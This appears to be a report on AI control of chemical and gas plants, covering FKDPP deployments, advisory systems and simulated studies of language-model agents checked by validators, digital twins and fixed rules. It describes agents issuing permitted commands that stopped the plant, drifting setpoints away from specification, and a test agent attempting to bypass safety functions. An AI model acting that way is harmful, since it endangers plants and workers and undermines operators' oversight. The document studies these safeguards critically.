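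Operators used to set two of the column's valves by hand, trying to keep the liquid level steady, the product pure and steam use low at the same time. Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that supplied the AI, explained why conventional controllers had failed at this. Ordinary control loops work poorly when there are several disturbances at once, and rain or snow could suddenly change the outdoor temperature. Advanced process control, which uses a predictive model to give the loops their setpoints, works poorly with rapid vaporisation and large changes in the raw material.

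At Yokkaichi, people had been doing the work of control loops around the clock, and the AI took over from them. The case is unusual because the AI started at the lowest layer of control.

### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. Like other reinforcement learning algorithms, it uses the scores from trials to adjust a policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state of the plant.

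Each part of the name refers to a way of learning from few trials. "Factorial" means that the policy has a separate part for each valve, so the algorithm need not consider every combination of movements. Ten valves with five possible movements each have almost ten million combinations, but only 50 individual movements. "Kernel" refers to a measure of similarity, which the algorithm uses to estimate how good an action would be in a new state from its results in similar states. "Dynamic policy programming" is a way of updating the policy cautiously. In outline, each update looks for the policy with the highest value of

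expected score − (1/η) × D,

where D measures how far the new policy departs from the old one and η sets how freely it may change. With a small η, a few misleading trials cannot overturn what the controller has already learned.

Engineers set the controller's goals through its score, or reward. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute called the design of the reward the key to reinforcement learning (Yokogawa, 2023). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller loses one point for each percentage point of error in the liquid level and two points for each tonne of steam per hour. Holding the level exactly takes 5 tonnes of steam per hour and loses 10 points. Relying more on waste heat takes only 3 tonnes but lets the level drift by 3 percentage points, which loses 9 points in total, so the controller learns to let the level drift. If the engineers double the penalty for level errors,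 the second option loses 12 points and the controller learns to use more steam. In any such system, people still decide the trade-off between quality and energy, even when the controller operates the valves.

### The claim that it needs no model

Trade magazines have described FKDPP as not needing models. According to Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, it can learn directly from operating data rather than from pre-built process models, and needs only 30 learning trials. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, on the Saudi plant, also says it works "without predefined models", but also reports that Yokogawa trained it in a high-fidelity plant simulator.

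For Yokkaichi, Yokogawa built a simulator, which is a kind of model, from the column's design information, and FKDPP learned to control the column by training on that simulator. The trade magazines' claim is therefore defensible only in a narrow technical sense. The algorithm contains no equations for the column and learns from the results of its trials, wherever they take place, whereas model predictive control uses its model to calculate every move.

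In practice, the owner still has to supply an adequate model, but the controller uses it during training rather than during operation. This can make errors in the model harder to detect. Operators can compare a predictive controller's forecasts with what the plant then does, which tends to expose a poor model. If the simulator was wrong about the column, FKDPP's policy may contain the error without producing any forecast that would reveal it. The heating controller that saved money in simulation but lost money in a real factory shows how serious such errors can be.

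Thirty trials is few enough to make training on live equipment conceivable. Yokogawa had tested the algorithm in 2019 on a training rig of three water tanks, where a bad trial does little harm. But few owners would accept even one bad trial on a column full of butadiene, which is highly flammable.

### From the simulator to the valves

The project ran from August 2020 to February 2022, with a subsidy from Japan's economy ministry. After the training, the two companies tested the controller on past operating data to see whether it was stable and how it responded to problems. They then gave it live data and checked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. During this evaluation, the operators typed the AI's valve positions into the control system themselves, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Like Google's data centres, Yokkaichi therefore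 used its AI in advisory mode before giving it direct control.

The AI moved the valves itself for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reported that people only had to monitor it and that the product met its specifications. The existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, stayed in place. The companies had also planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

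A member of the production team recalled that several operators phoned him during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The team also told Yokogawa that it had no worries at all, since the plant had safety instrumentation and anyone could stop the AI and return to normal operation. Both recollections may be honest, but operators who phone for permission don't seem sure that the decision is theirs, and the call takes time.

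Returning to normal operation is also a weaker fallback at Yokkaichi than in a cooling system. Google's data centres and Trane's buildings returned to automatic rules, which don't depend on an operator staying in practice. At Yokkaichi, a skilled person used to control two valves manually, and Masataka Masutani, a production manager at the plant's owner, gave the retirement of experienced staff as a reason for wanting the AI. The longer the AI runs well, the fewer people will be able to take over from it. If a new version of the AI fails, the team expects to go back to the current one, but that would not help with a broken sensor or a failed computer.

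### A year of operation and the 40% figure

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after nearly a year of further testing. Yokogawa reported that control stayed stable through the seasons, as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. A Yokogawa consultant told Chemical Processing that the system was still running in December 2025. Almost four years of controlling one column is better evidence of reliability than any simulation, although the plant's staff went too far in calling the controller 100% reliable. They say it holds the level within 5% of its target, and they would like 2%.

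Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same AI model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. But the company's later article describes a new, more stable version that began work in April 2022, after the shutdown. The old version may have still worked, and the team may have simply preferred a better one. Even so, an owner should not conclude from Yokkaichi that a learned controller can be left alone when the plant changes.

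The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam, which is a company figure. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam used under manual control to maintain the liquid level, so the figure covers neither the whole plant's steam nor all the column's heat. If waste heat supplied 70 units of heat and steam 30, a 40% cut in steam would save 12 of the 100 units. The 40% figure appeared only after the longer test. Yokogawa's 2022 announcement gave no percentage, though trade press accounts often attribute the figure to the 35-day run.

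Manual control was a fair baseline, since the plant had been using it, but it was easy to beat. Staff said a person cannot operate both valves at the same time. The saving shows how much the plant gained by automating a task that had been hard to automate. It is weak evidence of how much FKDPP would save on a column that already had a well-tuned automatic controller.

### Several controllers at Fadhili

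Aramco, the Saudi oil company, used the same algorithm for a larger job at its Fadhili gas plant. Natural gas often contains carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide. An acid gas removal unit washes them out with a solution of amines, chemicals that bind both gases. It then heats the solution with steam to release the gases so that the amines can be reused. Too little amine leaves the natural gas impure, while too much wastes steam and pumping power.

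Yokogawa (2025) announced that multiple FKDPP agents now control this process directly and in coordination. Each agent is a trained controller, not a language model. Yokogawa again trained the agents in a simulator and evaluated them before connecting them to the plant's control system. They then took over the unit part by part, in three phases, until they controlled its core process. Engineer Live counts the simulator work as the start of the phases, but Yokogawa's account is probably more reliable because the company did the work.

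The plant's interlocks and safety functions remained intact, which matters more at Fadhili than at a chiller plant. However, interlocks inside the control system share equipment with the AI's commands, and only a separate safety system is independent of both. The agents took over one section at a time, which also limited how much could go wrong at once and presumably let operators get used to them before they took over the core process.

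Yokogawa reported that the plant used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, with far fewer manual interventions. It called these initial results and said a detailed evaluation was still under way. It gave no baseline, so the comparison could be with the previous month, the same season a year earlier or a period with the agents switched off. Gas composition and weather both affect the unit, and either could account for part of a 10% difference.

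### Advice at Marl and Antwerp

Evonik Oxeno has a separation problem similar to the one at Yokkaichi. It extracts 1-butene, another hydrocarbon with four carbon atoms, from a mixture of chemically similar compounds, which takes a great deal of energy. Conventional simulations can find efficient operating conditions for this kind of separation column, but they may take hours, and the raw material may have changed by then.

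The company's COMPAS project gets round this by doing the slow calculations in advance. Evonik describes the steps:

1. Engineers describe the process with physical equations and laboratory data, and check the simulation against real operating data.
2. They run the simulation for more than a million possible operating scenarios, many of which the plant has never been in.
3. They train AI models to reproduce the results of the simulation.
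4. The trained models take in current plant data and recommend an efficient way of running the plant within seconds.

Evonik calls these grey-box models because they combine known physics with learned patterns. The recommendations appear on a dashboard, and the operator makes the final decision. Operators had been running the process with a safety margin, making the product purer than the customer required in case conditions changed. The models show operators how much of that margin they can give up.

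The company's researchers described the method on 14 October 2026 in the journal *Chemical Engineering & Technology*. According to Chemical Processing's summary of the paper, the 1-butene distillation used 6% less steam per day on average after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024, and the product stayed within specification. The researchers also applied the method to a reactor process that joins butenes into larger molecules.

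A journal paper by the company's own staff is better evidence than a press release, but it still relies on a before-and-after comparison. Evonik's own article gives the saving as about 6% of *specific* steam consumption, which normally means steam per tonne of product. If a column's steam use fell from 100 to 94 tonnes a day while its output of 1-butene fell from 50 to 47 tonnes, it would use 6% less steam per day but the same amount per tonne. The daily and per-tonne savings are roughly equal only if output stays about the same. Evonik also claims a cut in carbon dioxide emissions of more than 8.8%, without explaining why it is larger than the cut in steam, and hopes for long-term savings of 9 to 18%.

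Evonik's AI now only advises operators, but Chemical Processing reports that the company is developing automatic transfer of the AI's results to the plant control systems and is working towards a self-optimising production network. A new owner may have to decide whether to give the AI that control. *Evonik-CFO rechnet mit Verkauf der C4-Chemie im ersten Quartal* (Ridder, 2026) reports that Evonik's finance chief expects to have news of a sale of the business in the first quarter of 2027. Whoever decides will have two years of recommendations to study. The ones that operators rejected deserve the most attention, because in each case the operator either caught a mistake by the AI or turned down a saving.

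### Five to ten minutes' warning

Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant has even less authority. It works with the company's existing control system, combines past and current plant data, and uses language models to warn operators of problems before they occur. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports that Chevron and TotalEnergies piloted it before its release in April 2026. In the pilots, it predicted incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm would have sounded.

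That is a substantial gain for an operator who needs five minutes to diagnose a fault and close a valve, but it depends on the fault developing slowly. In the imaginary tank whose inlet valve sticks open, the alarm sounds two minutes after the fault begins. No analysis of the tank level could give a warning five minutes before that alarm, because the fault would not begin for another three minutes. The assistant can help with a heat exchanger that is gradually clogging or a pressure that is creeping upwards, but alarms and automatic protection still have to handle sudden failures.

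The average also presumably excludes alarms that the assistant failed to predict, since they have no warning time, and it does not account for false warnings. If only 10 of the assistant's 40 warnings in a week preceded a real alarm, operators would soon start to ignore it, however early those 10 were. To allow a comparison with a simple trend display, the companies would need to report the share of alarms predicted and the share of warnings that proved correct.

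### Why the savings cannot be compared

| System | Reported result | Baseline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FKDPP at Yokkaichi | 40% less steam | Steam used to hold the level under manual control | Company figure from a field test of about a year |
| FKDPP at Fadhili | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | None given | Company's initial results |
| COMPAS, 1-butene distillation | 6% less steam on average | Operation before the dashboard | Paper by the company's researchers |
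| Honeywell's assistant | 5–10 minutes' warning on average | Time at which the alarm would have sounded | Pilot results in the trade press |

The table's percentages don't prove that direct control saves more than advice, because each is a share of a different amount. If manual control at Yokkaichi had used 2 tonnes of steam an hour to hold the level, a 40% cut would save 0.8 tonnes an hour, while a 6% cut on a column that uses 20 tonnes an hour would save 1.2. The starting points also differ, and a plant with no working automatic control has more to gain than one with modern controls and a cautious safety margin. None of these companies has reported a proper test, which would run the same column with the same AI and alternate between advice and direct control, much as Luo and colleagues alternated between their AI and the old rules.

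### Technology, task or owner's choice

Evonik's operators still enter the settings, even though the technology to automate that step exists. Yokogawa describes three levels of authority for AI: setting the valves, entering setpoints for existing control loops, or suggesting setpoints to a person. Advanced process control has been passing setpoints to control loops for years, so an optimiser that produces an answer within seconds could do the same. Evonik would have to add write access, limits and a fallback, which is serious but familiar engineering work.

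The task explains more of the difference in authority. The valves at Yokkaichi needed frequent adjustment day and night, and an AI that only advised on each movement would have left the operators with the same work. Operators presumably choose efficient operating conditions for a column less often, and they can consider a recommendation without falling behind. When software gives early warning of trouble, the trouble may have many causes, and the right response depends on which one it is. An operator with ten minutes' warning can look for the cause. It makes sense to leave the response to people for now, particularly when the software relies on language models.

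Neither the danger of the material nor a shortage of skilled staff explains the pattern. Fadhili removes a poisonous gas and Yokkaichi boils a flammable liquid, yet the software has direct control at both plants. At Oxeno, where the butenes are also flammable, it only advises. ENEOS Materials wanted to offset the loss of experienced operators, but Evonik is also worried about a scarcity of skilled staff, which is partly why it regards autonomy as a strategic necessity. Its digital chief, Henrik Hahn, described autonomy to Chemical Processing as a gradual journey.

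That leaves the owner's choice, and the clearest evidence for it comes from Evonik's Singapore plant. In April 2026 Evonik and Imubit (2026), an American supplier, announced a pilot there of Imubit's AI platform, which can do anything from giving advice to controlling a plant automatically. Evonik chose to run it in open loop, or advisory mode. The companies are using it to estimate how long a catalyst will last and to examine trade-offs between output, yield and energy. They said any later deployment would depend on the results and on Evonik's safety governance. They are also setting performance baselines during the pilot, which should make its results more credible than most.

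JSR made a different choice under different circumstances. It had a task that everyone at the plant wanted to automate, a public subsidy, and a supplier eager to show that its algorithm could control a real plant directly. Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa already knew Masutani from their work on a committee that wrote guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety. Such connections may have influenced which plant went first, although no scale of autonomy measures them.

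Timing may explain some of the contrast between Evonik and JSR. Yokkaichi's AI passed through an advisory stage within the eighteen-month project, whereas Evonik's has been giving advice for about two years and the company is now preparing the automatic transfer. If Evonik completes that step, the difference in authority over the two columns will largely disappear, though its AI would probably still choose setpoints rather than move valves.

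Direct control by AI remains uncommon in this industry. *AI in chemical engineering* (Chew, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Siemens, concludes that AI is most useful in the near term where it supports existing engineering practice, and that autonomous operations are still largely at the research stage. The review describes reliable deployment as the main bottleneck.

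A survey by the automation supplier Schneider Electric seems to contradict them. It asked 400 executives in energy and chemicals and found an average autonomy of 3.52 out of 5, but a plant could reach that score without any AI. On the scale it used, from the consultancy ARC Advisory Group, ordinary control loops count as Level 2 and programmed responses to known faults as Level 3. At Level 4, a system might switch to a standby pump when the first one fails and notify the operator.

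## Language-model agents in simulated plants

A simple programmed rule can start a standby pump when the main pump fails. It is harder to work out why several alarms are sounding at once and which available commands would help. Control room operators do this work today, and in 2026 researchers tried giving it to language-model agents. Such an agent is a large language model with tools for reading plant data and requesting actions. Because a model that responds sensibly to one fault may propose a harmful action for the next, researchers have also been testing action validation, which checks each proposed action before it reaches the plant.

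### Twenty faults in an imaginary acetone plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested both the agents and the checks on a simulated plant at Imperial College London. The plant turns isopropanol, a solvent, into acetone and hydrogen in a heated reactor, then purifies the acetone in a distillation column. It makes about 4 tonnes of acetone an hour. It has eight control loops, 22 alarms, 11 independent safety functions, and standbys for five of its pumps. The chemistry is partly invented, because the real reaction normally takes place in the gas phase at much higher temperatures.

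The agent works above the control loops. It can change a loop's setpoint within a fixed range, change the feed rate, start a standby pump, or request emergency cooling or the release of gas. It cannot move a valve directly, retune a loop or bypass a safety function. No person approves its commands, so it has direct control within those limits.

Each decision goes through these steps:

1. A statistical monitor compares 42 measurements and controller outputs with their normal pattern.
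2. A diagnosis program, or a language model in some runs, ranks the likely faults.
3. The software looks up the affected equipment in a database of the plant's parts, limits and possible remedies, and writes a short brief.
4. The language model proposes up to three commands and gives its reasons.
5. The software rejects any command that is malformed or out of range, and passes the rest to a validator.
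6. If the validator rejects the proposal, the model receives the reasons and may try again, up to a total of four proposals.

Ten of the scenarios have a single fault, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low. Seven have two faults and three have three. A fault that would shut the plant down lasts until at least ten minutes after the shutdown would have happened. The researchers then remove it, as if a repair crew had finished. The agent therefore has to keep the plant running until the repair and leave it in a state it can recover from.

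Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop, and the plant lost $399,000 compared with fault-free operation. Vyas and Mercangöz assumed a charge of $20,000 for each stop, so the 18 stops account for $360,000, or 90% of the loss. The dollar figures therefore mostly reflect the number of stops. They are also for an unattended plant, where nobody responds to alarms and a simulated operator only resets the safety functions after the repair. A staffed plant would presumably lose less.

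### Five ways to treat a proposal

The researchers compared five arrangements. In the first, every command the plant could execute was carried out without review. In the second, the same language model judged each proposed command against written criteria in a separate call.

In the third arrangement, the software ran each proposal on a digital twin, a simulated plant, for 30 minutes of plant time and looked for one that restored normal operation. If none did, it sent the best proposal, as long as that proposal did better than no action.

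The fourth arrangement applied fixed rules from a framework called ADMIT. The agent had to fill in a record for each action, and the software checked that the record was complete, that the measurements it cited were real and relevant, that it named the hazard, and that the agent had the authority to act and had followed the operating procedure. The fifth arrangement added a prediction of what the action would do to the plant. It ran the action on the digital twin for 30 minutes and rejected it if the plant would cross a safety limit, or come much closer to one than it would with no action.

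The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios in the main test series. The last three models are small enough to run on a local computer, and the numbers in their names are their approximate sizes in billions of parameters.

| Check | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language model as judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
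| Fixed rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and prediction | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Almost all of the reduction in stops and losses came from having an agent rather than from adding a validator. Without a validator, the first three models each cut the stops from 18 to 7 and recovered $233,000 to $235,000, or about 59% of the loss. With a validator, they had 5 to 8 stops and recovered $209,000 to $265,000, or 52 to 66%. Of the twelve combinations of model and validator, two had fewer stops than the same model without a validator, one had more and nine had the same number. Each combination ran once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance.

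The number seven keeps recurring because seven of the scenarios involve a condenser that loses its cooling or a leaking drum, and most of the arrangements failed on these. Two others never stop the plant. Of the remaining eleven, eight involve a failed pump with a working standby. A programmed rule that starts the standby could probably have prevented most of those eight stops without any language model, and comparing the agents with such a rule would have been a harder test for them. The last three, in which a hydrogen vent or a pressure sensor goes wrong, take almost three hours to stop the plant and depend more on judgement.

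### The smallest model

The fixed rules made the biggest difference to Llama 3.2 3B, cutting its stops from 13 to 7. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unchecked agent issued no commands, so there were no bad commands for a validator to block. With the rules in place, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the required record and the rejection messages may have guided the small model towards a usable command, but they did not test this separately. If they are right, much of the benefit came from the record the agent had to fill in, and a better prompt might have worked as well.

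When Llama judged its own proposals, the stops rose to 15. The judge was the same model reading much the same information, so it was likely to repeat the original mistake. HSE gave the same warning about human checkers. With GPT-5 nano, the judge reduced the stops slightly, from 7 to 6.

In an earlier series, however, the judge raised GPT-5 nano's stops from 9 to 11, while the digital twin and the fixed rules each reduced them to 5. The judge let through some proposals that led to a shutdown and rejected others that could have helped. In that series, the agent could make a new decision every five minutes while the monitor detected the fault, whereas in the main series it acted only on new events. An agent that intervenes frequently seems to need checking more than one that acts rarely, but the diagnosis method and the feedback also differed between the two series, so the cause is uncertain.

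### Permitted commands that did harm

An agent can do damage with a command well within its authority, as the leaking drum case shows. The drum collects the liquid that condenses at the top of the column. With no agent, the leak stopped the plant after about 36 minutes. The unchecked agent lowered the setpoint for the drum's level. This brought the target closer to the falling reading, but the level loop then drew more product out of the leaking drum, and the plant stopped after about 13 minutes.

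With the digital twin, the agent gave a command to reduce the feed and raise the temperature target at the top of the column. The column then drew less liquid from the drum, so the drum did not run dry before the repair.

In another scenario, the valve that vents hydrogen from the reactor gradually lost most of its capacity. Agents without a check, or with only the language model as judge, kept cutting the feed and changing the pressure setpoint. The plant kept running through the original fault but stopped roughly 50 minutes after the repair, because the drum, elsewhere in the process, had run low. A check of reactor pressure alone would have missed the low drum level.

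Giving the models more information did not reliably help. In a follow-up on six failed scenarios, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini received an operating manual and extra descriptions of the control loops. In several trials, both models still proposed sending more liquid from the drum back to the column while the drum was emptying.

Validators can also fail by rejecting too many proposals. In the earlier series, the digital twin accepted the first proposal in only 3% of decisions, because it checked for a full recovery within 30 minutes. The arrangement worked because the software could fall back on a partial remedy. The rule-based arrangements had no such fallback and sent no new command after the last rejection. This may be why adding a prediction to the fixed rules raised the number of stops from 5 to 7 for GPT-5 nano and from 7 to 9 for Llama, even though the prediction was perfectly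 accurate.

Rules can also be incomplete. When the researchers ran a test agent that made deliberately inadmissible proposals, the rules blocked it in 12 of 20 cases, including all four attempts to bypass a safety function. Those four attempts would have failed even without the rules, because the plant accepts no such command from the agent. Removing a dangerous command is a stronger protection than checking each request to use it.

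### No feasible action and too little time

In four scenarios the condenser loses most of its cooling. Vapour keeps rising from the column, but the condenser can liquefy little of it, so the pressure climbs and the drum drains. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated the permitted actions one at a time and found none that kept the plant within its limits. A combination might still work, since the agent may send three commands together. If none does, the best response is to call for help or shut the plant down in a controlled way. An agent scored on avoided stops gets no credit for recognising this.

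The simulation's clock also stopped during each decision, so the agents had unlimited time to think. In reality, this plant would stop about 414 seconds after the failure of its reflux pump, which returns liquid to the top of the column. Mistral 7B with the digital twin took an average of 405 seconds per decision, which would leave about nine seconds to start the standby pump and restore the flow, even if the alarm sounded immediately. GPT-5 nano with the fixed rules averaged 28 seconds. Faster computers would shorten these delays, but an agent and its validator would still have to finish within the process safety time, just as an operator does.

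The digital twin had another unrealistic advantage because it copied the simulated plant exactly, including the fault. Engineers building a real digital twin have to estimate the plant's condition from its sensors, and their model will contain errors, as the simulator of the factory heating system did. The safety functions in the acetone plant also read the true state of the process instead of the faulty sensors, which the alarms at Buncefield could not do.

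### An agent above a distillation column

The acetone agents acted only when something went wrong, whereas Rosenthal (2026) tested an agent that sets targets all the time in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher. Rosenthal fixed the criteria for the main comparison before producing the agent's results and published the code and run records, both of which make the work easier to check.

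The simulated column is a standard test case in process control. It should deliver a top product that is 99% pure and a bottom product that contains only 1% of the lighter substance. Every five minutes, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposes a setpoint for each of these two values, and a model predictive controller below it adjusts the flows. Rosenthal compared four arrangements:

- ordinary control loops with fixed setpoints;
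- model predictive control with fixed setpoints;
- model predictive control with setpoints from the agent;
- the same, with a safety check on each of the agent's proposals.

The score is the integral of the absolute error, which grows with both the size and the duration of a deviation:

IAE = ∫ |actual value − specified value| dt.

If the purity of one product is 0.02 away from its specification for 30 minutes, it adds 0.6 to the score. Lower is better.

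The main comparison covered 16 operating conditions away from the column's normal one, and the agent worked without the safety check. When the column started off specification and had to reach it, the agent's error was about 35% of the error of model predictive control alone. When the column was already on specification and the controllers had to counter a change in the feed, the agent's error was about ten times that of model predictive control alone, at 3.90 against 0.38. Both comparisons use the 95th percentile of the runs, so they reflect bad runs more than typical ones.

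The predictive controller relied on a linear approximation of the column, which becomes less accurate under unusual conditions. An agent that revises the setpoints can partly compensate for this. When the column is already on specification, the setpoints usually don't need to change. An agent that repeated the specification would have matched the predictive controller, so the tested agent's extra error came from unnecessary changes.

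The favourable result deserves some suspicion. The predictive controller had fixed tuning, and Rosenthal did not test a nonlinear version or one that adapts its tuning to the conditions. More than half of the agent's 800 runs at reaching the specification collapsed before finishing, and a comparison that leaves them out would overstate the agent's performance. A second language model, Nemotron-3-Super, completed only 33 of its 800 runs at this task, and Rosenthal does not treat them as confirmation. The unfavourable result is more robust because Nemotron also did worse than predictive control at countering disturbances, although its error was only 1.7 to 2 times as large.

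Rosenthal also tried the agent above ordinary control loops, a setup that would spare an owner the expense of model predictive control. Every run finished, but the column did worse in all four feed disturbances than with the same loops alone.

### The 30-minute look-ahead

The safety check works much like the digital twin in the acetone plant. For every proposal, the software copies the current state of the simulated column, applies the proposed setpoints to the copy, and simulates the next 30 minutes with the controllers working normally and the feed unchanged. Nine limits apply throughout, covering the purity of both products, the amount of liquid at the top and bottom of the column, physically possible compositions and flows, and the range of the equipment that adjusts the flows.

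If the simulated column breaks a limit at any point, the software blocks the proposal, records which limit was broken and by how much, and keeps the last setpoints it accepted. If it has not yet accepted any, the run ends.

The check was useful against one failure. When the feed rose by 20% at one operating condition, the bottom product became less pure, and in 6 of 10 runs the agent moved the setpoint to match. The controller then held the column at the worse value. In one run without the check, the share of the lighter substance in the bottom product was heading for 69%, instead of the specified 1%.

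With the check, the median error fell from 6.40 to 0.49, close to the 0.38 for predictive control alone. However, the check did not detect the drift at first, because each small change was harmless for the next 30 minutes. By the time it blocked a proposal, the last accepted setpoint was already wrong. It could therefore keep the drift from getting worse but not reverse it, and none of the runs that Rosenthal examined returned to specification within the hour.

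Rosenthal traced the drift to a prompt that told the agent to minimise the error but did not make clear that the specification was fixed. Adding one instruction, without any safety check, removed the drift from all ten runs and cut the median error to 0.13. For this fault, clear wording worked better than simulating every proposal. But Rosenthal wrote the instruction after seeing the failure, whereas the check limited the damage from a problem nobody had foreseen.

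### Why the check blocked 590 proposals

Rosenthal then ran the agent with the check 200 times, at four operating conditions. The check blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, or about a third. A single limit caused 534 of these blocks. It capped the top product's purity at 0.99, which was also the specification.

After most of the disturbances, the controller settled the column between 0.00004 and 0.0006 above its target. This broke the limit, so the check blocked proposals even when the agent asked for exactly the specified purity. Under one of the four conditions, where the unchecked agent had behaved well, the specified purity failed the check at the first decision, so all 50 runs ended before the disturbance began.

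Rosenthal also reports that the check corrected 318 harmful proposals. These overlap with the 534, because both figures come from sorting the same 590 blocks in different ways.

| Sorting | Group | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| By the limit broken | Top purity above 0.99 | 534 |
| | Any other limit | 56 |
| By the effect of the block | The specification replaced a harmful proposal | 318 |
| | The specification replaced itself | 221 |
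| | The run ended because there was no earlier setpoint | 51 |

The totals show how far the groups must overlap. At most 56 of the harmful proposals broke some other limit. One of those 56 blocks ended a run, so it does not belong to the 318. The number of harmful proposals that the top-purity limit blocked is therefore at least

318 − (56 − 1) = 263,

or 83% of them.

The 318 corrections are therefore much weaker evidence that the check can tell good proposals from bad ones. At the column's normal operating condition, the check blocked 11 of 12 proposals in every run of three scenarios. It would have blocked the column's fixed specification too, and often did. The column then ran on that specification without influence from the agent, and its error was equal to or lower than the unchecked agent's. The improvement came from ignoring the agent, so an owner could get the same result for less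 money by not installing one.

Rosenthal similarly warns about the check's 100% detection rate. The same simulation blocks proposals and determines which ones count as unsafe, so a perfect score is guaranteed.

The simplest remedy is to leave a gap between the target and the limit. A purity target of 0.989 would be 0.001 below the limit, which is more than the largest overshoot Rosenthal measured. Rosenthal recommends such a gap but has not tested it. It is also doubtful that this limit belongs in a safety check, since a slightly too pure product wastes energy but normally endangers nobody. Trane's facility managers had a similar problem when they wrote contradictory limits. In both cases, the software applied the limits correctly, and people had to fix the limits themselves.

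### The moisture sensor in the timber kiln

Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, describes a test in which agents, unlike the distillation agent, received some inaccurate measurements. At RISE, a Swedish research institute, the agents monitored a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill. They had to diagnose faults and could request actions within preset limits. One of the kiln's moisture sensors gradually began to give false readings. None of the models identified the fault, and no alarm sounded, although the false readings led to timber damage in the simulation.

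The magazine does not name the models or say how many runs there were, so readers cannot estimate a failure rate from the result. But the result illustrates a general problem with slow sensor drift. Suppose a kiln should dry timber to 12% moisture, but its sensor has drifted until it reads 3 percentage points too high. The controller keeps drying until the display shows 12%, by which point the timber is at 9%. An agent that sees only the display cannot tell that the timber is too dry.

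In the acetone plant, the statistical monitor confirmed a faulty pressure sensor within a minute. That error was large and sudden, and the reading no longer agreed with the other measurements. To catch a drifting moisture sensor, an agent would need other measurements to compare it with, such as a second sensor, the weight of the timber or the heat used for drying. Joakim Eriksson, who built the RISE simulator, told the magazine that an agent's tools limit how well it can perform, by restricting what it can see, and how much harm it can cause, by restricting what it can do.

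RISE is working on better descriptions of industrial data, including what each sensor measures, where it is, its unit and its plausible range. An agent needs this context to know that 50 °C is normal in a timber kiln but may indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. A plausible range would not help much in detecting a drifting kiln sensor, because the readings can stay within that range for a long time.

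The kiln test is part of a project to connect industrial control systems to modern IT. The project has 11.8 million Swedish kronor in funding and runs for three years, to April 2029 (Vinnova, *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*, 2026). It plans to work on secure AI close to the process and run pilots in production, which should provide better evidence than one simulated kiln.

### What stronger models could and could not fix

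The Imperial College and distillation experiments used small or inexpensive models, well below the best available in late 2026. The 100 runs of GPT-5 nano in the main series together cost $1.58 in fees. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the best current models could do.

Stronger models would probably make some of these mistakes less often, such as ignoring a standby pump, misreading an ambiguous instruction or filling in a record incorrectly. Diagnosis may improve too. In the acetone plant, GPT-5 mini ranked a true fault first in 18 of 20 scenarios, compared with 15 for GPT-5 nano and 14 for a simple program that used no language model. But GPT-5 mini did no better with the draining drum, so accurate diagnosis does not guarantee the right command.

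No model could restore the condenser's cooling with commands that don't affect it. A model also couldn't detect a drifting sensor from readings that look normal, although it might ask someone to measure the timber by hand. A stronger model might also notice and report that a specification lies exactly on a limit. A person would still have to relax the limit, because letting an agent relax its own limits would defeat their purpose.

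However capable a language model is, its permissions should be enforced outside the model, as they are in the acetone plant, where no command can bypass a safety function. The joint guidance led by CISA and ASD's ACSC also advises against using language models for safety decisions.

A sensible next test would be to run the agents in shadow mode at a real plant, where they would face imperfect sensors and actual time pressure. The experiments also don't compare the agents with trained operators facing the same faults. Vyas and Mercangöz say their software could support such a comparison, as long as the people and the agents have the same information and time to respond.

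## Nuclear control rooms: a regulator's levels and experiments with operators

Google's data centres and the column at Yokkaichi both depend on people to step in if the AI and its automatic safeguards fail. The nuclear industry has long studied whether people can do this, since a crew may watch a reactor run normally for months and then have to handle a serious fault. Nuclear regulators have also begun to sort AI by how much it leaves to the crew.

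### The US regulator's five levels

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's nuclear plants and expects their owners to seek approval for uses of AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 lists five levels of AI and autonomy. The plan describes the levels in general terms, so the examples in the last column are only illustrations.

| Level | What the AI does | What is left to people | Illustration |
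|---|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | Nothing | Everything that conventional automation does not do | A conventional protection system shuts down the reactor when a reading passes a fixed limit |
| 1: Insight | Helps with optimisation, guidance or business processes, with no effect on plant safety, security or control | All decisions | A program sorts maintenance paperwork |
| 2: Collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control | Vetting the recommendations and carrying them out | A program recommends which pump to start during a disturbance |
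| 3: Operation | Makes such decisions and carries them out | Oversight | A program adjusts the reactor's power while the crew watches |
| 4: Fully autonomous | Operates, controls and adapts | Nothing the system relies on | The same program runs with no crew |

A protection system is at Level 0, even though it may shut down a reactor before anyone could approve the shutdown, because it follows rules people wrote in advance. The NRC calls this automation and distinguishes it from autonomy, in which training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does.

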